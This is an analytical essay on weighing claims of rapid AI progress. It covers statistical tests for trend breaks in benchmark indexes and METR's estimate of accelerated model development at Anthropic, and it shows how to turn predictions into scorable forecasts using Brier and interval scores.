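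Many anecdotes are also about work that METR doesn't measure. Its suite has no task that could test whether Opus 5.5 makes more enjoyable games than Fable 5, as Willison's experience suggested, or whether GPT-6 Astra is good at identifying the owners of old sketchbooks, so a steady trend in software tasks isn't evidence against either report.

People may describe AI capabilities in the same terms as METR's results but mean something different. If someone writes that AI now does "a week of work", GPT-6 Astra's result supports this only for self-contained tasks, at about a 50% success rate, and only if a week means the time a newcomer to the project would need. Based on the ratios METR found between newcomers' and experienced contributors' times on its own code, someone who already knew the project would finish the same work in two to eight hours.

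## Telling a jump from a trend: coding agents in late 2025

On 26 February 2026, Andrej Karpathy wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He said programming had changed in that month rather than gradually, as it usually does. Willison quoted him the same day, and many other programmers have described something similar. If Karpathy is right, measurements of AI progress should show a jump at the end of 2025.

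Karpathy's account of his own work is less absolute. According to The Decoder, he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left 20% to agents, then reversed those shares in December. So agents were already somewhat useful to him in November. When he said in October that agents "just don't work", he was talking about agents in general, which he thought lacked a working memory and couldn't reliably handle complex computer tasks. His view of coding agents therefore changed less than the two quotations suggest. Even after December, he advised programmers to watch the agents closely, because they made the subtle mistakes of a hasty junior developer.

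Other people put the change in November. In the description of his tag for posts about it, Willison credits Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. On 4 January he instead credited Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 "in November", although OpenAI didn't release GPT-5.2 until December. Paul Ford, a writer who used to run a software company, wrote in the New York Times that Claude Code "suddenly got much better" in November. Max Woolf, until then a sceptic, wrote that Opus 4.5 and its successors were an order of magnitude better than the models of a few months earlier, and complained that nobody could say so without sounding like a "hype booster".

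In a post that Willison quoted on 27 December 2025, Boris Cherny said he had merged 259 sets of changes in thirty days, adding 40,000 lines of code and removing 38,000. He said Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had written every line. This is good evidence that an expert could leave all the typing to the agent, but it can't show a jump, because he gave no count for the thirty days before Opus 4.5. Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

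Some users noticed little or no change. One programmer gave Opus 4.5 a detailed specification, an architecture and a step-by-step plan for a note-taking app, and saw almost no change since August. The programmer suspected that the enthusiasts were all using the model for a narrow range of tasks, and that everyone else blamed their own lack of skill and kept quiet.

### One scale for many benchmarks

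Testing these claims requires a measure that covers many releases, but Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Epoch's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. If models A and B were tested on one benchmark and models B and C on another, B's results make it possible to compare A with C.

Indexes of this kind use a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index that it built from mathematics questions:

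p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One more unit of ability raises that to 73%, two units to 88% and three to 95%. Equal gains in ability therefore add less to a benchmark score as it nears 100%, and the index corrects for this.

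Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A point has no natural meaning, so "twice as fast" only means twice as many points a year. A scale with different spacing could give a different ratio. The index also depends on which benchmarks exist, and people design new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do.

### Predicting the next release

To look for a jump, a tester can fit a straight line to earlier releases, extend it to the date of the new one, and work out how far from the line a model could land if nothing had changed. Epoch AI has published dated scores for models that set records on its index, and five of them are enough for an example:

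| Model | Release date | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |

The best-fitting line rises by 14.4 points a year and reaches 154.6 on 18 November 2025, the day Google released Gemini 3 Pro. That model was the strongest of the month on this index, and its score of 154.0 was almost exactly on the trend.

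The prediction also needs an interval. For a straight line, the 95% interval is the prediction plus or minus

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + d²/S)

In this example:

- s is 1.23 points, the typical distance of the five models from the line.
- n is 5, the number of models.
- d is 0.72 years, the time from the models' average release date to the date of the prediction.
- S is 0.47, the sum of the squared differences (in years) between each release date and the average.
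- t is 3.18, a multiplier that is large because five models say little about how much scores vary.

The resulting margin is ±5.9 points, so any score between 148.6 and 160.5 would have been consistent with steady progress. A jump smaller than five months of ordinary progress would have gone undetected.

Gemini 3 Pro wasn't the model that programmers praised most, and the index covers much more than coding. METR's time horizons are more relevant, but they don't show clearly whether there was a jump. Extending METR's trend since 2023 from GPT-5 to the release of Opus 4.5 gives 218 minutes on the original suite and 381 minutes on version 1.1. Opus 4.5 scored above the trend on the original suite, at 289 minutes, but below it on version 1.1, at 320.

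### One step or a steeper slope

Even a score far above the interval wouldn't show that progress had sped up. Suppose the trend is 14 points a year and a model released three months later gains 7 points instead of the expected 3.5. Progress may have taken a single step of 3.5 points and then continued at the old pace, or the pace may have doubled:

| Months after the last model on the old trend | Old trend | Single step | Doubled pace |
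|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +3.5 | +7 | +7 |
| 6 | +7 | +10.5 | +14 |
| 12 | +14 | +17.5 | +28 |

The two explanations give the same prediction at three months but differ by more than ten points by twelve months, so a tester can only tell them apart by waiting for more releases.

This problem arose with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of eight of its models, up to Opus 4.6, on its own version of the index. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. But Opus 4.7, which came out soon afterwards and belongs to a family of smaller models, was only 1.0 point above. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought Mythos might mark an acceleration but called it a single data point. An unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic might be unable to sustain,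 could also explain the jump.

### Choosing the date after seeing the chart

Testing for a break where a chart seems to bend makes it easier to mistake chance for a real jump. Suppose progress is steady and the differences between eight successive gains are pure chance. If someone names the midpoint in advance, the probability that all four later gains are larger than all four earlier ones is 1 in 70, or 1.4%. Someone who looks at the chart first can choose any of the five splits that leave at least two gains on each side. The probability that at least one of those splits has every later gain larger than every earlier one is 9.6%, nearly seven times as high. Choosing among several benchmarks as well would raise the probability further.

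Karpathy and the others dated the jump from their own work, not from a chart, so later analysts can test for a break in November or December 2025 without searching the data for one. The fairest evidence comes from models released after the claim, since Opus 4.5 inspired it.

Even when a break is real, its date can be uncertain. One analyst refitted the trend in METR's time horizons thousands of times, leaving out a random fifth of the models each time. Half of the estimated breaks fell between February and May 2024, but one in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or earlier. Epoch AI dated the break in METR's time horizons to October 2024.

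### Faster progress from 2024

Epoch AI's index does show a lasting acceleration, but it began more than a year before the December jump Karpathy reported. In Epoch AI's first analysis, the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year after that. Scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the earlier pace is too.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested this more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability, ranging from a straight line to a curve that rises to infinity. It then judged each curve by how well it predicted later results not used in the fitting, mainly those from the next six months. An unnecessary bend doesn't improve a curve's score on this test, because the bend has to improve predictions of new results.

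Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the index, METR's time horizons and the set of mathematics questions. Two lines predicted these measures best, one for ordinary models and one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and also improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. So 2024 appears to have brought both a jump and a faster trend, although several other accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well.

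The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies haven't been training for this sort of work. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone undetected. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Such tasks suit *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

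Epoch AI also checked whether more frequent releases had created a false acceleration. If a company splits one large improvement into four small releases, a chart that counts each release gives that period more weight. The acceleration remained when Epoch AI filled in the days between releases and compared days instead of releases.

### A separate break at Anthropic

The overall frontier follows whichever company is ahead, so it can hide changes in individual companies' pace. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist separates the index by company. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't change. Anthropic's pace then roughly doubled in late 2025, and the company overtook OpenAI. The frontier's pace didn't double twice, so it isn't four times what it was originally.

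This is the best statistical support for the testimony, since Anthropic made the model that most of the enthusiasts praised. But nostalgebraist warns that the data are sparse and noisy, and separating them by company leaves even fewer models on each line.

METR has examined the same change from inside Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimates behind that conclusion:

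| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's version of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The third row matters more than the interval above it because it shows how much the result depends on the analyst's choices. If the figure were 1.1, there would be almost nothing to explain. The conclusion also covers only well-specified tasks. News stories like AP's (2026), which says that Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year ago, leave out that qualification.

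Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Outsiders can't check what the redacted data show, so they have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, so they are less likely to have read the data wishfully.

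Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that it also fits a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. On this reading, progress did accelerate, but by less than METR's figure and starting in 2026. dprkay adds that the error bars are large enough that the whole pattern could be noise.

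### Why Anthropic sped up

METR guesses that about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration comes from AI making the company's researchers more productive. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. So even METR's account gives little support to the idea that AI-assisted research produced the change programmers noticed in December.

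The rival explanation is that Anthropic's speed-up came from large-scale reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's had in 2024. nostalgebraist asks why two similar breaks should have different causes, when nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 one because they weren't good enough yet. METR's finding about compute doesn't rule this out, since a company can change how it uses its compute without increasing the total any faster. At least one Anthropic researcher also favoured a non-AI explanation, according to a remark in METR's report that dprkay quotes, but Anthropic redacted what the explanation was.

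If Anthropic sped up because reinforcement learning arrived late, it should settle at its new pace, and other companies needn't speed up at the same time. If it sped up because AI is accelerating research, any company whose researchers have good coding agents should benefit, and the pace should keep rising as the agents improve.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, believes that AI is speeding up research there. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. But this is an executive's remark rather than a measurement. The lab's faster launches don't prove him right either, because a company can release models more often without improving them any faster.

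OpenAI's figures are mixed. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI researchers' use of coding tools had grown about tenfold since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. If AI assistance alone could double the pace of research, experiments should be among the first things to increase. A separate measure of how well OpenAI's models predict text after their initial training did improve suddenly around March 2026. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks most of that improvement has ordinary causes, since OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up initial training, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once.

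Anthropic's newest figures don't yet show which explanation is right. Lifland (2026) reported in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* on 4 December that an internal model had scored 186.3 on Anthropic's index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best public model. One commenter calculated that, at the pace from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, the score would have reached about 185 by mid-November. That suggests the faster pace has continued without clearly rising further. The late reinforcement learning explanation predicts this, but a few months of AI-assisted research could produce the same pattern.

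### Better models, a crossed threshold and faster progress

The programmers were right that the models had improved. Some of the best evidence comes from a reply to the programmer whose note-taking app went badly. The person replying worked on a million lines of code and kept one real task for testing models, converting about 2,000 lines of test cases to a new framework. Opus 4.5 managed it with little steering. Sonnet 4.5, released two months earlier, made more mistakes and took three times as long, for a similar cost. The size of the improvement varied between standard benchmarks. According to figures Willison collected that November, OpenAI's new GPT-5.1-Codex-Max beat Sonnet 4.5 by only 77.9% to 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, but by 58.1% to 42.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents at a computer's command line.

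Many programmers probably did cross a threshold too, the point where delegating work to the models began to save them time. A steady rise can feel sudden at that point, and even Willison called the models only "incrementally better" on 4 January. This would explain why Karpathy reversed his 80/20 split within weeks while the index stayed on its trend line. It would also explain why people disagree over dates and why the note-taking app's author saw no change, since different jobs reach the threshold at different times. But nobody measured Karpathy's success rate before and after December, and he said he was also still learning to use the tools.

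The testimony is weakest as evidence that progress sped up. The frontier was still on its existing trend in November 2025. Anthropic's own pace probably did rise around then or in the following months, but users could hardly have noticed by December. If its pace had doubled from 14 to 28 points a year at the start of October, Opus 4.5 would have scored only about two points higher at its release on 24 November than it would have without the change. For comparison, Epoch AI's 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro's score is nearly seven points wide.

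## Turning claims into forecasts that can be scored

Karpathy's claim that coding agents began to work in December 2025 was hard to check partly because nobody had written down beforehand what "work" meant. A claim is much easier to check if it names a task suite, a threshold for success, a date and a probability.

In October 2026, Willison claimed that AI-built games had reached an inflection point, which he mostly credited to Opus 5.5. To test this, someone could write 40 one-paragraph game descriptions and have Opus 5.5 and Fable 5 each build all of them, in the same harness and with the same limits on time and money. Three players who don't know which model built a game would try it for 15 minutes, and the game would succeed if at least two wanted to keep playing. The tester would promise to publish the results by 31 January 2027. "It just works now" then becomes four questions. The probabilities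 here are invented, because Willison didn't give any.

| What the claim might mean | Question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do it | Will Opus 5.5 succeed with at least 1 of the 40 games? | 98% |
| It does it reliably | Will Opus 5.5 succeed with at least 30? | 35% |
| Earlier models couldn't | Will Fable 5 succeed with 2 or fewer? | 30% |
| Progress has sped up | Will the best model of early January beat Opus 5.5 by more games than Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5? | 25% |

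The time from Opus 5.5's release to early January is roughly the same as the time between the releases of Fable 5 and Opus 5.5. The last question is still a weak test because it is based on only three models.

### When the wording decides the answer

Even careful forecasters write questions that turn out to be ambiguous. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence, including five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of December and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. Cotra checked all ten on the same blog in August 2026, with a lot of help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

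One of the easier tasks was to organise a child's birthday party. Fable thought an AI had probably done this somewhere without anyone documenting it, while Sol thought it probably hadn't happened yet. Cotra leaned towards Sol's view but marked the result as unclear. A rule that only documented cases count would have settled the question.

One of the harder tasks was to write a paper publishable in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. Cotra had mostly been thinking of the mathematics when making the forecast, and felt that AI had met the target "in spirit".

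A forecast can also miss because the forecaster misread the question. Cotra predicted that AI companies' annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) would reach about $17 billion in December 2025, and the survey's organisers put the result at $30.5 billion. Cotra had at first read the question as asking for the whole year's revenue, which did come to about $17 billion.

Questions about time horizons have to specify the version of the task suite. The answer to "Is GPT-5's 50% horizon longer than three hours?" is no on METR's first suite (138 minutes) and yes on version 1.1 (214 minutes). The method of analysis also matters, because METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, shortened Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%.

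Sometimes an outsider has to make a claim precise enough to test. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* spells out what that would mean and puts the chance at around 6%. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but says it would have been better if the company had also predicted what would happen before then.

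### Recording the claims that nothing changed

People should register a claim on the day they make it, in a place where they can't quietly edit it. The exact date matters because the best score on a benchmark can change a lot in a week. Cotra registered a forecast for FrontierMath on 13 December 2024, when the best score was about 2%. About a week later, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24%.

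People who report jumps should also register when they see no jump. Suppose a user reports a jump after 8 of 20 releases, and a task suite confirms 6 of them, a 75% success rate. That rate has to be compared with the rate at the other 12 releases. If the suite finds a jump at 9 of those, the rate there is also 75%, and the user's reports did not help distinguish releases with a jump from those without one.

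In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly compelling arguments that 2025 would bring very fast progress, perhaps a time horizon of eight hours by August. After GPT-5 came out, he wrote that progress had been somewhat faster than in the past but had involved no very large jumps. He gave a doubling time of about 135 days so far that year, compared with 185 in 2024, so later readers can check the claim.

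The choice of which claims to log can determine how accurate forecasters appear. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the "loudest" public predictions. By early September it had settled five, and only one had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions tend to be extreme, so these results are weak evidence about forecasts in general. The State of AI Report, an annual review, instead grades every prediction it makes. Of 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, so 48% were full hits. That rate would be good for long shots but poor for predictions made with 90% confidence.

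Predictions should also be scored only after their deadlines have passed. A prediction that something will happen by 31 December can come true in August, but it usually can't fail until the year is over. If five of ten such predictions eventually come true, someone who counts only the ones settled by August will find a success rate of 100%.

### The Brier score

Meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way of scoring probabilities in 1950. The usual modern version is:

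Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

Suppose someone says ten times that they are 90% sure a new model will pass a test, and they are right five times. If each forecast is scored by its squared error, where lower is better, each success adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each failure adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The average is (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.41. Someone who claimed to know nothing and said 50% every time would have done better, scoring 0.25. If nine of the ten models had passed, the 90% forecasts would have scored 0.09.

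Exaggerating doesn't pay under this rule. If an event's true probability is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when the forecaster gives the true probability. The second term is due to luck, and no forecaster can avoid it. For the enthusiast, with q = 0.5, the two terms are 0.16 and 0.25.

Statisticians call a rule that rewards honesty in this way a *proper scoring rule*. Such rules can also test methods of measurement. Nguyen and Fithian used a set of them to check their revised time horizons against results they had held back, and the revised horizons did better.

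*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. A calibrated forecaster's 80% claims come true about 80% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Suppose 50 of 100 releases pass a test. One forecaster says 50% every time. Another says 80% for half the releases, of which 40 pass, and 20% for the other half, of which 10 pass. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a better Brier score (0.16 rather than 0.25, where lower is better) and is more useful to someone deciding which models to try.

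Cotra chose two groups of five tasks to test calibration, expecting AI to do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. By August, AI had clearly done two of the easier ones. Opus 4.7 and Fable had finished Pokémon games, and several systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. A simple visual novel also seemed within reach, but AI was still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra thought AI was getting through tasks 30% to 50% faster than predicted.

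If AI has completed four of the easier tasks and none of the harder ones by the end of the year, Cotra will score 0.10. The question about the mathematics paper is ambiguous, and counting the paper as a success would make the score 60% worse, at 0.16.

### Ten claims that count as two

Five forecasts can't show much about calibration. Even if Cotra's 80% probabilities were all exactly right and the tasks were independent, there would be a 26% chance of three or fewer successes. With 20 independent claims at 80%, the share that comes true still has a margin of error of about ±18 percentage points.

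Claims about AI releases are also far from independent. One new training method can improve several companies' models on many benchmarks in the same few months, and a forecaster who expected it will look right about all of them. If n claims all have the same correlation ρ with one another, they contain about as much information as this number of independent claims:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten claims with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent claims. Someone who correctly called ten jumps in one good year may have only about as much evidence of skill as someone who called two unrelated ones. A better record would cover several years, including slow ones, and several kinds of work.

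### Cotra against the trend line

A forecaster also has to beat a *baseline forecast*, a simple prediction that anyone could make. For a task suite, the obvious baseline is to extend the past trend. The forecaster's skill is then:

1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

The enthusiast who scored 0.41 against a baseline of 0.25 has a skill of −0.64. A forecast equal to the baseline has a skill of zero, even when it is accurate. For example, Cotra predicted that the top score on Epoch AI's index would rise from 154 to 169 during 2026. The index had been growing by 15.5 points a year, so that forecast can show little skill beyond knowing the trend.

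In January, Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% time horizon on METR's suite, at 4 hours and 49 minutes. Cotra's median forecast for the longest one METR would report by 31 December 2026 was 24 hours. Cotra gave a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 hours (the 20th percentile) and about 40 hours (the 80th).

By March, Cotra had decided this was much too low. As *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains, METR estimated that 19 software tasks in its suite would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. Agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure it.

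Faisal reports that the best models in METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, reached a time horizon of about a working week. The table below compares the forecasts with that result, assuming a working week means 40 hours. The trends start from Opus 4.5 and use METR's doubling times from its first task suite. The last column gives errors in doublings because horizons grow exponentially.

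| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Horizon | Error if the result is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend from 2019 to 2025 | 20 hours | 1.0 doublings too low |
| Cotra in January | 24 hours | 0.7 too low |
| METR's trend since 2023 | 26 hours | 0.6 too low |
| METR's trend since 2024 | 62 hours | 0.6 too high |
| Cotra in March | over 100 hours | at least 1.3 too high |

So the January forecast that Cotra gave up after seven weeks currently looks better than the March one that replaced it. But this could easily change, because METR may report a longer horizon before the year ends. If the March guess counts as exactly 100 hours, it will be closer than the January one for any result above 49 hours. METR's new suite also contains different tasks from the one Cotra had in mind. A track record should include both forecasts with their dates.

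The table also shows why forecasters have to choose the baseline in advance. Depending on the starting year, the trend gives anything from 20 to 62 hours, so someone who chose it afterwards could make Cotra look good or bad. *METR Time Horizons* argued early in 2026 that the faster trend would probably slow down in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer increase their spending on reinforcement learning so quickly. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

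To score a whole range instead of a single number, forecasters can use the *interval score*:

width of the range + (2 / α) × distance by which the result falls outside it

α is the probability the forecaster gave to results outside the range. Cotra's 60% range leaves 40%, so the distance outside the range counts five times. The range of 15 to 40 hours spans 1.4 doublings, so any result inside it scores 1.4. A result of 80 hours would be one doubling outside and would score 6.4. A very wide range is unlikely to miss the result, but it never earns a good score. For example, a range of 10 to 80 hours would score 3 for any result inside it.

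Cotra worded the 80th percentile of the forecast as a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately, "probably around 40 hours" in reality. A result of 40 hours would fall right at that percentile. This wording describes the forecaster's uncertainty honestly, but if METR reports only that a horizon is longer than some figure, nobody will be able to score the forecast.

### Nearly everyone expected too little

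In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The forecasts came from superforecasters, AI experts, the general public, the heads of AI companies and Todd himself, who had joined a forecasting panel called LEAP in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
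| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's 32% for FrontierMath was higher than most forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

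Mathematics surprised people most. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an unsolved problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, a forecast that will get a Brier penalty of 0.86 if the solution holds up. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had foreseen such progress, and in 2025 the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". People should put probabilities on dismissals like this too. A forecaster who had given a 2% chance to something that then happened would get a penalty of 0.96.

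Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Todd had also expected a benchmark score that rose from 2% to 4% to later rise from 10% to 12%, when a rise from 10% to 20% would have been closer to the same amount of progress.

These results don't justify believing every enthusiastic post about a new model, but a reader who discounts such a post should rely on the trend instead, and the trend was steep. Horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, so even someone who had never read a success story should have expected tenfold growth in a year. Many sceptics seem to have replaced "this release is a breakthrough" with "not much is happening", which was the worse forecast.

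Todd's review has weaknesses as a scorecard. Todd chose the questions and was also one of the forecasters, though the review includes harsh self-criticism. It appeared before the end of 2026, so forecasts that underestimated progress had already proved wrong, but many that overestimated it had not. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out to be too high. Most forecasters also made the same mistake about the same trend, so their misses are closer to one large surprise than to a dozen separate ones.

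Earlier results were more mixed. For 2025, Epoch AI found that the median forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly close to the actual scores. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters expected 62% and the best model reached 82%. Cotra overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark.

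*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's figure at around $65 billion.

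### A forecast based on redacted evidence

On 10 November 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Before this update, Daniel Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast among them, with a 50% chance of arrival before 2029.

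Their biggest reason was METR's assessment that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had barely changed their forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November.

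That looks like a bad miss, but it isn't certain that the event happened. At the low end of METR's estimate, the pace would be 1.3 times the baseline and AI would be responsible for 80% of the increase, so the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.24-fold.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn this evidence into a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
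| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending how much more productive people say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The first two methods both use the recent fast pace, so an error in METR's estimate would affect both. The last uses people's reports of their own productivity, which Lifland and colleagues acknowledge may be too optimistic. They also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

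Outsiders can't tell whether the evidence that Anthropic redacted justified such a large change. But a conclusion drawn from private evidence can still be part of a track record if somebody records it with a date. METR (2026) did something close to this on 9 November, when it published observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 that it had recorded on 23 September, based partly on information from Anthropic. It thought the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Readers can't see all the evidence behind that judgement, but they can compare it with later public tests. But Anthropic was able to review and edit the text before publication, so an independent record would need to fix the wording before any such review.

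A company or evaluator could also publish a *cryptographic hash* of a confidential document, which is a short code calculated from the document's contents. Changing a single letter would change the code, so when the document becomes public, anyone can check that it is the original. The hash doesn't show that the document was accurate. A company could also publish hashes of ten documents and reveal only the one that proved right, so it should list all ten and say when it will release each.

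The evidence should also change forecasts of things the public can see, such as the scores of later models. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher may never have a clear answer, because no company is likely to dismiss its human researchers to find out whether AI can replace them. But suppose Anthropic's old pace was 14 points a year on its version of the ECI. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4, so eight months after its release, the company's best public model should score about 189 at the old pace and 198 at double the pace. METR's staff and forecasters who had seen only the redacted report could each register a probability that the score will be above 193. If METR says 70%, the others say 40% and the model scores above 193, METR's squared error is 0.09 and theirs is 0.36. Over enough such questions, the difference would show how much the hidden evidence improved METR's forecasts.
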